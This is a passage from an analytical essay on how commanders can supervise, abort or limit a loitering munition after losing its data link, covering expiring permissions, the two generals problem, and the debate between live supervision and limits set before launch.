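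The 2018 paper attributes this to ambiguity. "1 hour" could mean that somebody saw the fog an hour ago or that it will last another hour. The result suggests that a bare number is a poor way to show the age of information, not that the age should be hidden. "Last seen 30 minutes ago, your limit is 5" is hard to misread. A growing region on the map may be even clearer, although none of these experiments compared one with a fixed icon.

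The studies also all kept the person in contact with the machine. Mercado's students could catch the planner's mistakes because they had information it lacked and could still overrule it. The studies' results therefore apply to decisions before launch and after reconnection, but only indirectly to the half hour in between.

### Supervising vehicles over broken links

Underwater vehicles often lose their connection, which makes them the closest comparison to a weapon that is out of communication. *Keep Me in the Loop* (Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2018) describes a chat assistant added to an existing map display for such vehicles. Operators could ask the assistant about the mission's progress, and it warned them about faults and low batteries.

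Sixteen experts took part, all from the company that makes the map display. They watched a recorded simulation at eight times normal speed. The experimenter paused it at set points to ask a total of eight questions, such as whether the battery would last until the recovery point. On average, participants answered 85.2 percent correctly, and the lowest score was 62.5 percent. Those who got more of their answers from the chat knew more about the mission. The correlation was strong, at 0.72, after the researchers adjusted for how much participants said they preferred to think in diagrams and spatial relations.

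This is weaker evidence for the chat assistant than it looks. Every participant had both the chat and the map, so the study had no comparison group, and attentive people may have used the chat more. The study also did not vary link quality. It shows that experts can keep track of a vehicle when updates arrive, but not how much they would know after the updates stop.

Other researchers have tried to improve the connection or make operators less dependent on it. *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (2018) pairs the same chat assistant with a surface vehicle that relays messages between underwater acoustic and radio links. *Comparison of tele-operation and supervisory control for navigation and driving* (Witus, Ellis and colleagues, 2010) compares remote driving over a degraded link with a method in which the operator marks a goal on the screen and the ground vehicle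 drives there by itself. Delays matter less with the second method because the operator sends a destination instead of steering commands.

More recent work covers fleets, but most of it addresses only part of the problem. *MoRoCo* notes that methods for supervising several robots typically rely on consistent and reliable communication, and that researchers have not yet formally addressed guaranteeing timely exchanges over restricted links. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) had 18 people watch a ground vehicle and a drone for hazards, with visual signals, touch signals or both. Participants rated their own awareness, and self-ratings cannot identify someone who wrongly feels well informed.

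None of these studies from 2025 and 2026 tests a weapon. An older thesis, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), comes nearer, though it examines boredom rather than lost contact. Its participants supervised uncrewed vehicles on a simulated mission to search for, track and destroy targets, and had little to do for long periods.

### Too much information, or a signal that gives the weapon away

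Some would object that all this reporting does harm. More information can overwhelm the operator, and every transmission can reveal where the weapon is.

The evidence is mixed on whether more information overloads people. Chen and colleagues expected in 2014 that it would mean more work, but Mercado's experiment did not support this. The 2018 paper cites a study by Helldin and colleagues in which people classified targets with an automated aid. When the aid showed how accurate and how certain its sensors were, people classified more targets correctly, but they took longer and their workload rose.

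The number of machines may matter more than the detail about each one. *FleetScape* (2026) tested drone pilots with a three-dimensional map. Their score for perceiving the status of their drones was 0.88 with five drones, but with larger fleets it fell to 0.59, then recovered slightly to 0.63. Overload is hardly a problem for an operator waiting for news of a single silent munition, but it becomes a problem when 20 munitions regain contact together.

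The risk that transmitting will expose the weapon is harder to dismiss, since a commander may have ordered radio silence for good reasons. But the reports can be very short. The vehicle that Rahmati and colleagues tested in New Jersey waters produces 56 bytes of motion data a second, and their standard message holds 32 bytes. Sending one such message every ten minutes would take about a thousandth as many bytes as sending all the raw motion data. While the link works, the operator's information would be no more than about ten minutes old, and the weapon would still be silent almost all the time.

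Scheduled reports also help the operator judge a silence. If one report in five is normally lost, independently of the others, three in a row will fail by chance only 0.8 percent of the time. In practice, losses tend to cluster, for example when the weapon is behind a hill, so a crew should treat three missed reports as a strong warning but not as proof of an attack.

Reporting by exception saves more transmissions. In Rahmati and colleagues' system, the vehicle and the control centre predict each other's actions. The vehicle sends only short check-point messages while the measurements match the prediction, and a priority message when something unexpected happens. If the event is urgent, the vehicle chooses its own course until an order arrives. Otherwise it keeps to the original plan while it waits.

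This method has two serious weaknesses for a weapon. Without the check-point messages, silence could mean either that all is well or that the weapon has crashed. The weapon also can report only what its sensors and software register as unexpected, so the captured radar, for example, would never trigger a message.

People also lose track of machines that report only exceptions. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* used a simulation to estimate how many aircraft one person can manage. Even for a highly automated system that needs the operator only for exceptions, the estimate fell by 36 percent once the model included delays from lost situational awareness.

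If the operator reads the records after the mission, the weapon does not have to transmit and risk exposure, and the operator has time to study the data without being overloaded. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) compares three ways of reviewing a simulated search mission by a team of people and robots: a virtual spectator's view, a screen recording and a spoken description. A similar review of a weapon's mission could improve the next commander's decision to launch, but it would come too late to protect anyone the weapon had already hit.

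These methods work best together. A commander could require a short report every ten minutes where the risk of detection allows it, an immediate message before any attack, and a full record from every weapon that returns. The message before an attack is the most valuable because somebody might still object, though an objection is useful only if it can reach the weapon in time.

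## Stopping or changing an attack over an unreliable link

When the munition in the example detects the signal it is searching for at minute 42, nobody has been able to send it an order over the data link for half an hour. The operator may still have enough time to intervene, but no longer meets the ICRC's other two conditions for intervention, having lost current situational awareness and the main means of acting.

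### Knowledge, time and a mechanism

A supervisor needs all three at once. In 2003, American Patriot air defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, killing the pilots. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* points out that the operators had physical access to the system and could disable it before it shot down any more. They had a mechanism but not enough time to save the first two aircraft. The munition's commander may have time to act but no mechanism.

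Time matters because a failing system keeps doing damage until somebody corrects it. According to Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, the damage it can do depends on how hazardous its task is and how long the correction takes. Part of the delay comes from the link, and part from the operator, who has to realise that something is wrong and decide what to do. An operator can stop an attack only if

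a + d + s + r < T

where a is the time the weapon's alert takes to arrive, d is the time the operator takes to understand it and decide, s is the time the order takes to travel back, and r is the time the weapon takes to respond. T is the time between the alert and the last moment at which the weapon can still break off. If T is 60 seconds, messages take 15 seconds each way, the operator needs 25 seconds and the weapon needs 10, the total is 65 seconds. The attack goes ahead although the link works and the operator made the right decision.

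The ICRC suggests safeguards that guarantee an alert before the weapon attacks, with enough time to act on it. In this case, a ten-second pause would be enough. When the link is down, a pause only helps if someone has decided beforehand what the weapon should do if it gets no answer.

In Scharre's worst case, an autonomous weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. A loitering munition can attack only once, but a hundred munitions with the same faulty software could each make the same mistake.

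Intervening quickly is not always safer. The ICRC notes that an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and that switching from autopilot to manual control can be catastrophic if the pilot does not know the current situation. An operator who regains contact at minute 35 and immediately takes over steering could do more harm than one who first checks where the munition is. The risk also depends on which command the operator gives.

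### Recall, abort, disarm, retarget or destroy

"Calling off" a weapon can mean giving any of several orders, which place different demands on the link and carry different risks.

| Order | What the link must carry | Harm the order can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: return to a recovery point | One short order, and often more contact for the landing | An armed weapon flies back over friendly troops, who may shoot at it |
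| Abort: break off the attack | One short order | The weapon is still in the air with a live warhead |
| Disarm: make the warhead safe | One short order | The weapon still comes down somewhere, and people nearby cannot tell that it is harmless |
| Retarget: attack something else | A new target or area, preferably with a current picture and a readback | A mistaken or outdated order causes a new attack |
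| Destroy: blow up or crash the weapon | One short order | Debris or an explosion may hit whatever is below, and nobody can undo it |

Nuclear missiles are a useful comparison because a mistaken launch would leave very little time to choose between these orders. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, Frankel (1990) proposed a system for stopping missiles after an accidental or unauthorised launch. Range safety officers could already destroy test missiles in flight, but the United States had never fitted its nuclear-armed missiles with a mechanism for doing this.

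Frankel thought disarming the warhead would be the cheapest and technically simplest method. He opposed relying on it alone because the country under threat would have no proof that the warhead was harmless, and might retaliate. For ballistic missiles, he preferred destroying the warhead far above the Earth, which would leave time for a decision and reduce the effects on the ground. For cruise missiles, he suggested that on receiving the message, the missile would disarm its warhead, turn towards an uninhabited area, climb to where others could see it, and transmit a signal giving its new course.

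A similar sequence would suit the munition during a ceasefire. The people underneath could see it climb and leave, but if it only disarmed, it would look to them like a live weapon. The order could still be very short, because the designers would have stored the whole sequence on board before launch.

Retargeting requires more information than aborting because it authorises a new attack. An operator can order the munition to stop without knowing much about the square. To send it to another radar at minute 35, the operator would have to know who is near that radar, but the munition's last pictures are from minute 12. A brief return of contact may therefore be long enough to abort the attack but too short to change the target responsibly.

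Someone also needs the authority to give the order. Frankel argued that the power to destroy a missile should rest with whoever can authorise its launch, and that both powers should pass down the chain of command together. If a forward crew has the transmitter but only a distant headquarters can approve an abort, the wait for approval adds to d in the inequality above.

### Backup channels and action outside the weapon

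A weapon that has lost its data link may still be able to receive an order to stop over a slower link, because the order needs far less capacity than live video. For a given transmitter power, sending fewer bits per second puts more energy into each bit, which makes the bits easier to distinguish from noise. Going from a million bits per second to 100 gives each bit 10,000 times as much energy.

Frankel calculated that a satellite high above the equator could deliver short destruct messages to warheads in space, repeating each several times, with a peak transmitter power of no more than 12 watts, about what an LED light bulb uses. But he allowed only for ordinary receiver noise, and enemy jamming would make the task much harder.

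A relay aircraft or satellite can restore contact in both directions. One-way broadcast suits radio silence better because the weapon only receives and so does not give away its position, but the commander gets no reply. Either backup is useful only if it does not depend on the same parts as the main link. For example, a second radio that shares the first one's antenna will stop working when that antenna breaks.

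A weapon may not respond to an abort command even when the link works. Defense One notes that software "kill switches" need both a functioning link and a system that still responds to commands. A munition whose computer has frozen may receive the command and keep flying.

When no order can reach the weapon, people can still warn those in danger, move their own forces or try to shoot the weapon down. In the earlier case of the captured radar, the simplest solution is to radio the troops who captured it and tell them to switch it off, so that the munition has no signal to attack.

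Warning an enemy is harder, but a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a precedent. It required each country to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk nuclear war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to make every effort to make it harmless or destroy it. Frankel complained that nearly two decades later the United States still had no way to do either to a missile in flight. Notifying the other government, however, requires only a link between the two governments.

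A commander bound by a ceasefire could likewise tell the other side that a munition will be searching the square until minute 60, so it can switch off its radars and keep people away. The warning would reveal part of the plan, and the other side may suspect a trick to make it shut down its air defences.

Shooting the munition down avoids that problem but creates others. Air defence crews would have to find a small aircraft somewhere within a 100-square-kilometre area, its wreckage could hit people, and shots fired after a ceasefire begins may look like a violation.

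### The two generals problem

When a backup channel loses some of its messages, no fixed number of messages can make both ends certain that they agree. Better radios can reduce this problem but never remove it. Gray (1978) named it the two generals problem in *Notes on data base operating systems*, although a version about two groups of gangsters had appeared in 1975.

Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. If both attack together they win, but if one attacks alone it loses. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, go through what happens even on a night when every messenger arrives:

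1. General A sends the message "attack at dawn". A does not know whether it has arrived, so A will not attack yet.
2. General B receives it and sends back an acknowledgement. B knows that A is waiting for this but does not know whether it has arrived, so B will not attack yet.
3. A receives the acknowledgement and realises that B is now unsure, so A has to acknowledge the acknowledgement. Now A is unsure again.

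More rounds only change which general is in doubt. To prove that no other scheme works, suppose that some number of delivered messages, k + 1, is enough. The general who sends the last one attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The other general must therefore attack even if that message is lost, because otherwise one division might attack alone. But then the last message makes no difference, and k messages are enough. Repeating the argument removes the messages one by one until none are left. With no messages, B has never heard of the plan, so no number of messages is enough.

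Halpern and Moses explain the result in terms of common knowledge. Write φ for a fact such as "we attack at dawn", and Eφ for "both generals know φ". Then E²φ means that both know that both know φ, and so on. The fact is common knowledge, written Cφ, if every level holds:

Cφ = Eφ and E²φ and E³φ and so on without end.

A coordinated attack requires common knowledge of the attack, but each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge about what the others know. Halpern and Moses prove that when delivery is not guaranteed, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have become so without messages. They give the time on a shared clock as an example of something that can become common knowledge without messages. At five o'clock, everyone who can see the clock knows the time and knows that the others know it.

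The munition's 60-minute limit works the same way. The commander and the weapon's software both have the limit before launch, so neither needs a message at minute 60, provided the clock is right and the software works. A permission that expires unless someone renews it also relies on a clock.

### Why an order to stop is easier

*A computer scientist looks at game theory* separates the result into two parts, that common knowledge is unattainable over such a channel and that a coordinated attack needs it. The second part does not apply to a simple abort, because a munition that stops alone has at worst missed a target, whereas a general who attacks alone loses the battle. One delivered message is enough if the munition's designers program it to stop on the first valid abort without waiting for further confirmation.

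An acknowledgement tells the commander that the order to stop arrived. The munition cannot detect whether its reply got through, but this does no harm because it has already stopped. If no reply arrives, the commander does not know whether the order or the reply was lost. A reply sent on receipt also doesn't show that the munition carried out the order. A second reply, sent after it has turned away, would be better evidence of that.

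Some orders do need coordination. Suppose friendly troops hold a hill next to an enemy radar, and the commander wants the munition to attack that radar instead of the one it was approaching. If the troops withdraw and the munition doesn't attack, they have given up the hill for nothing. If it attacks while they are still there, it may kill them. The commander wants each to happen only if the other does, which is the generals' problem again. A sensible commander would move the troops first, which doesn't solve the problem but means that a failure would lose the hill rather than kill the troops.

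The same reasoning applies to troops waiting to enter the square. They go in after a reply confirms that the munition has left, or after it must have run out of fuel. If the reply gets lost, they wait longer than necessary.

### A ceasefire at minute 30

A ceasefire begins at minute 30 of the example, and the commander hears of it immediately. The data link is still down, but suppose the munition also has a low-rate radio. Each abort message has a 30 percent chance of arriving, independently of the others, and the crew sends one every minute from minute 31 to minute 40. The chance that none of the ten arrives is

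(1 − 0.3)^10 = 0.7^10 ≈ 2.8 percent.

So the munition almost certainly receives at least one message before it finds the radar at minute 42. It would take 13 messages to get the risk that all of them fail below 1 percent and 20 to get it below 0.1 percent, but no number would bring it to zero. Starting late raises the risk. If the news reaches the commander only at minute 35, the crew can send six messages by minute 41, and the chance that all six fail is about 12 percent.

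The commander may still not know whether an abort arrived. If the munition replies once to every abort it receives, and each reply also has a 30 percent chance of arriving, each attempt has a 9 percent chance of being confirmed. After ten attempts, there is a 39 percent chance that no reply has come back. In that case, the munition has probably received an abort, but there is about a 7 percent chance that it has not (0.028 / 0.389 ≈ 0.07).

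The chance that at least one munition misses an abort grows with the number in the air. With 30 such munitions, it would be about 58 percent if whether each one received the abort was independent of the others. A munition that missed the abort would do harm only if it also found a target, but a commander could not honestly promise that every munition had stopped.

All these figures are valid only if each message succeeds or fails independently, which is not the case under jamming. A jammer that blocks the message at minute 31 will probably also block the one at minute 32. In every row below, a single message has a 30 percent chance of arriving.

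| How the losses behave | Chance that none of ten arrives |
|---|---|
| Each message is independent | 2.8% |
| 20% chance that jamming blocks all ten; otherwise each has an independent 37.5% chance | 21% |
| All ten arrive or none does | 70% |

In the second row, sending 90 more messages would reduce the risk only from 21 to 20 percent, because repetition does not overcome the jamming. One message with a 50 percent chance of arriving, sent over a separate channel that the jammer does not affect, would roughly halve the risk. Crews therefore gain more from adding a second kind of channel than from repeating the message many more times on the first.

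A real crew could not measure such odds during the jamming, but would have good reason to suspect correlated losses if other nearby drones had also lost contact. The commander should keep sending the abort and use those 12 minutes to warn everyone in the square.

### Whether an abort channel lets the enemy in

Armed forces object that an enemy may learn to send the message that stops a weapon. According to Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, General Power, who led the US Strategic Air Command, warned that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would make it possible to "dud" the weapon. The command refused to give its operational missiles the destruct mechanism that test missiles had, because it feared the Soviets might find a way to detonate them all in flight.

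That objection is much stronger for a nuclear deterrent than for a loitering munition. A deterrent would be worthless if an enemy could disable every missile at once, whereas an enemy who forges an abort to one munition achieves no more than they would by shooting it down. The harm is greater if an army depends on hundreds of munitions and an enemy could stop them all in the middle of a battle.

A false order to attack would be worse than a false order to stop. Defense One observes that the more autonomous a weapon is, the less an intruder has to do, because the weapon will carry out any high-level instructions the intruder changes. This is a good reason to build a backup channel that can only stop the weapon, and to have the weapon accept a new target only over the full link and with a readback. The Arms Control Association reports a similar principle in American nuclear forces, where the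 US Air Force requires software safeguards that make it far easier to inhibit a launch than to enable one.

The usual reply to the objection is authentication, in which the weapon checks whether an order comes from its own side. In Frankel's system, the missile and the control centre share a secret random code in advance, and the missile reacts only to that code. Someone who intercepts one code learns nothing about the next. The chance of guessing a code is the number of attempts the missile permits divided by the number of possible codes. Frankel put this chance at far less than one in a million, even with 100 attempts.

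Guessing is therefore a minor worry, but people can still steal or mishandle the codes. Frankel accepted that nothing could eliminate the risk of espionage. He suggested storing the codes in separate groups, or splitting each code so that no single centre held all of it. These precautions are a drawback in the ceasefire case, because every extra centre that must take part makes an abort slower and adds a link that can fail.

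A weapon system's actual security may also fall well short of its design. Borja (2020) cites a report that found basic faults in US weapon systems, such as poor password management and unencrypted communications. The study included nuclear weapon systems.

Authentication also makes messages longer, and on a noisy channel a longer message is less likely to arrive intact. If each bit independently has a 1 percent chance of arriving wrong, a 100-bit order arrives without an error about 37 percent of the time, and a 200-bit order only about 13 percent. Error-correcting codes repair much of this damage, but they need extra bits too. A munition that accepted damaged orders would miss fewer real aborts but would also be more likely to accept forged orders.

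Authentication stops an enemy from forging an abort but not from jamming a real one. Frankel could largely ignore jamming because he expected an accidental launch to happen outside an all-out attack, with the links intact. He also suggested that the destruct system could have a different role in wartime than in peacetime. That distinction is of little use for a loitering munition, which needs its abort channel during a war, when the enemy has the most reason to block it.

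## Limits set before launch and permissions that expire

Jamming that blocks an order to stop cannot block instructions already on board. The munition in the example takes off with limits on target type, area and time, and it can attack only once because the attack destroys it. Unless a backup channel works, these limits are the commander's only control over the weapon after minute 12.

The US military has restricted its autonomous weapons in this way for decades, according to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a think-tank paper by Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense. The weapons carried a library of approved target signatures and would not attack anything outside it. Their search areas and search times were also limited.

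### What each limit controls

| Limit | Uncertainty it bounds | What the weapon must measure | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | How much the scene can change after people last saw it | Time elapsed, or the time of day | The clock is wrong or restarts |
| Area | Which people and objects the weapon can come across | Its own position and the target's | Navigation error |
| Target type | Which of those objects it may attack | Signals, shapes or heat, to compare with a stored profile | Misclassification |
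| Number of attacks | How much damage a faulty weapon can do in total | Attacks made so far | The count is lost, or each weapon keeps its own |

Clock drift is a minor worry, since an ordinary quartz clock that is off by 20 parts per million gains or loses less than a tenth of a second in an hour. A restart is more dangerous. If the munition's computer restarts at minute 30 and begins a new 60-minute countdown, the munition will keep searching until minute 90. The time limit also has to apply to the impact, so if the final dive takes 20 seconds, the munition must not begin one in the last 20 seconds of its hour.

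Navigation errors are likely to be larger, because many weapons navigate by satellite signals that an enemy may jam along with the data link. With the wind drift assumed earlier, the munition's typical position error after 30 minutes is about 550 m. To stay inside the square despite an error twice that size, it would have to keep 1.1 km back from every edge. That leaves 7.8 × 7.8 ≈ 61 square kilometres, 39 percent less than the area the commander approved. Even a munition that stays inside the square may detect a radar just outside it, and a sensor that measures only direction cannot show which side of the boundary the radar is on.

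Commanders also have a reason to make the area larger. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s and never used in combat, flew to where the launch crew expected an enemy ship to be. CNAS reports that if the missile found nothing there, it searched the area the ship could have reached at full speed since launch. A longer flight meant a larger search area, which was more likely to contain other ships.

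A larger area makes the limit on target type less reliable as well. Suppose the square contains 20 civilian transmitters, and the munition has a 2 percent chance of mistaking any one of them for a military radar. If it checks all of them and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33 percent.

With twice the area and 40 transmitters, the chance is 55 percent. A smaller square reduces this risk but would not save the troops who captured the radar in the earlier case, because the munition would classify that radar correctly.

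A limit on the number of attacks is useful when the other limits have already failed. A single loitering munition can attack only once, so the limit is automatic, but it is hard to enforce across a group. If a commander wants to destroy three radars and launches ten munitions that cannot communicate with one another, none can detect whether the others have already hit all three, so all ten may attack. The commander can then reliably limit the number of attacks only by launching fewer munitions.

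### The timeframe-and-area clause

American policy explicitly requires two of these limits, on time and area. Under the 2023 directive, the Department of Defense must test its weapons and train their crews well enough to have "sufficient confidence" that the weapons will complete engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with what commanders and operators intend. The weapons must also stay within other relevant environmental and operational constraints. A weapon that cannot do this must break off the engagement or get further operator input, so one that is out of communication must break off.

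Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, compared this text with the 2012 version, whose drafting group he had led. The old clause limited only the duration of an engagement. The new one also limits the area and leaves room for other constraints. He concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. He also points out that the requirement is now softer, because testing and training no longer have to "ensure" that weapons behave this way, but only provide sufficient confidence that they will.

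The clause sets no maximum duration or area, however. Under this clause alone, a commander could order a two-day search of 10,000 square kilometres if the weapon reliably stops after two days and stays inside the area. Elsewhere the directive requires commanders to use weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, but again gives no figures. The clause does not name target type or number of attacks, though they could count as operational constraints. The text under negotiation in Geneva contains similar limits.

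The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the pending update of the directive and also called for annual reviews. The deadline for the update passed on 3 September 2026.

### Permission that ends unless someone renews it

A 60-minute limit set before launch runs for 60 minutes whether or not the link works. A commander can instead give the weapon permission to attack for a few minutes at a time and keep renewing it by radio. If the renewals stop arriving, the permission expires. The weapon may still be in the air with a live warhead, but it is no longer authorized to attack.

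Computer scientists have used the same idea, called leases, since the 1980s. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) deals with computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. The copies save time, but they become outdated when someone else changes the original, and the server may be unable to warn a computer that has crashed or lost its connection. A lease lets the computer rely on its copy for a fixed term. If another user wants to change the file during that term, the server either gets the leaseholder's agreement or waits until the lease expires. An unreachable computer can therefore delay a change but cannot go on using an outdated copy. Short leases keep the delay small.

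For the munition, the command post is the server and the permission to attack is the lease. If the commander wants to send troops into the square, the command post stops renewing the permission, waits for it to expire, and then sends them in. No message has to reach the weapon. In the ceasefire example, ten attempts to send an abort order over a poor radio channel left a 2.8 percent chance that none arrived. If the crew had been using the same channel to renew a five-minute permission, they would have stopped renewing it at minute 30, and it would have expired by minute 35 whether or not the channel was working.

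This works only if the clocks at the command post and on the munition are closely synchronised, an assumption listed in *Leases*, a set of study notes on Gray and Cheriton's paper. The command post should therefore wait a little longer than the full term, in case the munition's clock runs slow. The munition should also count the five minutes from the renewal's time stamp, not from when it arrives. Otherwise, if a congested link delays a renewal by two minutes, the munition keeps its authority for seven minutes after the operator sent the renewal.

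Gray and Cheriton's guarantee excludes Byzantine failures, in which a component behaves arbitrarily instead of stopping. In a weapon, these failures include software that fails to enforce the expiry and renewals forged by an enemy. Authentication helps against forgery, but the permission itself cannot make faulty software comply.

A renewal should also reflect a person's decision. If software at the command post sends one automatically every minute, the renewals show only that the link works, and they will continue even if the operator has left the room. Requiring the operator to press a button each time is better, although someone who has pressed it 40 times without incident may be pressing it out of habit.

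### Five minutes or sixty

The length of the permission is a compromise. Suppose the crew renews it every minute, each renewal extends it to five minutes, and 40 percent of renewals fail to arrive, independently of one another. The permission lapses needlessly when five renewals in a row fail. For any given five, the chance of that is

0.4^5 ≈ 1 percent.

But an hour contains many overlapping runs of five, so the chance of at least one needless lapse during the mission is much higher, about 30 percent. The table compares several lengths, assuming the last renewal arrives just as the link fails at minute 12.

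| Length of permission | When authority to attack ends | Chance of a needless lapse in an hour with the link working |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | Minute 15 | 92% |
| 5 minutes | Minute 17 | 30% |
| 10 minutes | Minute 22 | 0.3% |
| 60 minutes, no renewals | Minute 60 | None |

If the next successful renewal restores a lapsed permission, the munition is without authority only while the last five renewals have all failed, which adds up to about half a minute in an average hour. If a lapse ends the mission for good, the crew loses almost a third of its missions to ordinary radio trouble. Restoring the permission avoids most of these losses, but someone should first check that the situation has not changed.

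A short permission reduces the time the weapon spends beyond anyone's control. With only the 60-minute limit, nobody can stop the munition for 48 minutes after the link fails. With the five-minute permission, that period is at most five minutes, and the munition has no authority to attack the radar it detects at minute 42. If civilians enter the target zone 0.5 times an hour, as assumed earlier, the chance that at least one enters while the munition can still attack is 33 percent under the 60-minute limit and 4 percent under the five-minute permission.

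Renewing more often also helps, up to a point. If the crew sends a renewal every 30 seconds, ten in a row must fail before a five-minute permission lapses, and the chance of any given ten all failing is about 0.01 percent. But this doubles the number of transmissions, and each one can reveal where the command post is. The estimate also holds only if each loss is independent of the others. A hill that blocks the signal for six minutes will end a five-minute permission however often the crew sends renewals.

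The main military objection to expiring permissions is that an enemy can suspend the weapons by jamming their communications. If permissions last five minutes, an enemy could suspend every munition in the area with five minutes of jamming, without forging any messages. Armies want autonomous weapons largely because jamming stops remotely piloted ones. A five-minute permission lets a weapon keep operating through brief interruptions but not through a day of steady jamming. A commander who needs the weapon to keep attacking through a long loss of communication has to rely on limits set before launch that need no renewal.

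### The case for replacing supervision with limits

Horowitz's missile example, in which a commander authorises force and nobody can overrule the missile afterwards, rests on a more general argument that CNAS sets out as principles for using such weapons. It can be broken down as follows:

1. What has to be under human judgment is the decision to use force, not every step that carries it out.
2. Before launch, the commander can know enough about the weapon, the target and the surroundings, including any civilians, to make that decision.
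3. The limits confine the weapon to attacks that the decision covered.
4. The weapon obeys the limits.
5. Nothing the decision depended on changes before the limits run out.

If all of this is true, a live supervisor would have nothing to correct. Work concludes that supervision should be optional, depending on how long and how widely the weapon searches. He states the first three points more or less directly, and he expects testing to establish that weapons obey their limits. He only implies that nothing important changes, and most of the disagreement is about whether that is true.

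One argument against compulsory supervision is that it would be impractical. The CBU-105, a bomb that the United States used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small warheads over a group of vehicles, and each one finds its own target within seconds. Supervising them individually would require 40 operators. Another argument is that a strict rule might lead commanders to choose unguided weapons, which could do more damage to civilians.

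The CBU-105, however, is an easy case for his argument. It covers an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet (0.07 square kilometres), where very little can change in a few seconds. The munition in the example searches an area about 1,400 times as large for 48 minutes after losing contact. The United States also classes the CBU-105 as semi-autonomous because a person selects the group of vehicles.

CAPTOR supports the argument better. This deep-water mine, which the US Navy fielded in 1979, listened for submarines and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile one. Nobody supervised it once it was in place. According to CNAS, the risk of a mistaken attack was extremely low because there were no civilian objects deep under water, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew which areas to avoid. Advance limits were enough because little could enter the area that would have changed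 the commander's decision.

The same paper describes a weapon whose advance limits the Pentagon considered insufficient. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, could fly up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) for mobile missile launchers, attacking only targets that matched its library. It had limits on area, time and target type, and it passed its tests, but defence leaders refused to field it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially over larger areas or longer missions. Work acknowledges that a data link could have solved the problem but would have added costs and vulnerabilities. He presents the decision as evidence of American caution. It is also evidence that live supervision can provide something limits do not, at least for a weapon that searches land for as long and as widely as the munition in the example.

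### Changes inside the area, and limits that are too loose

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini object to the view, which they attribute to the Dutch government, that commanders can exercise enough control at the planning stage. They accept that planning-stage control may be of some use against military objectives that planners know about and can map in advance, but they consider it largely unhelpful for targets the weapon comes across while searching. They are most concerned about loitering weapons, because the conditions that justified a launch can change quickly while the weapon circles. A state has a duty to protect civilians throughout an attack, but its commanders and operators can no longer influence what happens after launch.

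On the five-level scale they use, a weapon that a person supervises and can stop is at level 4. A weapon that works only from goals set before launch is at level 5, which they consider incompatible with meaningful human control. By their standard, the munition moves from level 4 to level 5 at minute 12, although its limits stay the same. They want a person to confirm that nothing relevant has changed, even when an autonomous weapon attacks objectives that planners have mapped in advance.

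As their objection shows, a limit on area keeps the munition inside the square but gives it no information about a bus that has just arrived there. Just Security makes a similar point about the tank formation that scatters before a drone swarm arrives. The swarm could hunt individual tanks without leaving its assigned area, but this would arguably break the connection with the human judgment that selected the original formation.

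A defender of advance limits can reply that there is no need to detect changes if the limits are tight enough to make changes unlikely. The 33 and 4 percent figures above show how much a shorter period can help. This is a good reply where people know roughly how fast the situation changes, as they may on open sea. It is weaker near a road or a village, where the rate is hard to estimate and fighting makes people move.

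In reply, CNAS also questions the quality of human supervision. Mistaken identification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, and people made most of those mistakes. A supervisor watching the munition's video might therefore approve a bad attack or cancel a good one. But this mainly concerns whether a supervisor can recognise a target better than software can. The supervisor would still have the advantage of access to news such as a ceasefire.

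The second objection is that commanders may set loose limits even when they could set tighter ones. A commander who allows too little time or space may miss the target and have to explain why, whereas a generous limit usually has no visible downside. A larger area also saves the work of finding out exactly where the enemy is.

A tight limit on where a weapon may strike can also be set around the wrong place. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of a Russian drone strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July. Operators reportedly directed the drone towards the station, and its software then selected a target there, believed to be propane tanks. That conclusion comes from Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and investigators who examined the wreckage, so it is not independent. If it is correct,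 the drone chose its target within a very small area, but people had sent it to a place where civilians were likely to be.

Armed forces can respond by limiting the choices of the commander who launches the weapon. Work wants the chain of command to set limits in advance and to investigate any unintended attack on noncombatants. The Department of Defense already requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. They must also review a modified weapon if its intended surroundings or targets differ substantially from those they approved. This review applies to changes in the weapon, so it may not cover a commander who assigns the weapon a larger area but the same kind of target.

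A headquarters could close part of that gap by limiting time without contact according to location, for instance to an hour over open sea, five minutes over farmland and none over a town. A commander who wanted longer would have to ask before launch and explain what could change in the area during that time.

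## What the weapon does when the link is lost

The munition in the example kept searching after minute 12. Continuing the mission is also a fallback behaviour, and somebody chose it, if only by leaving the default setting unchanged. The designers could instead have programmed the munition to fly home, circle or make its warhead safe. Before any fallback can begin, the weapon's software has to detect that the link has failed.

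### From missed messages to a declared loss

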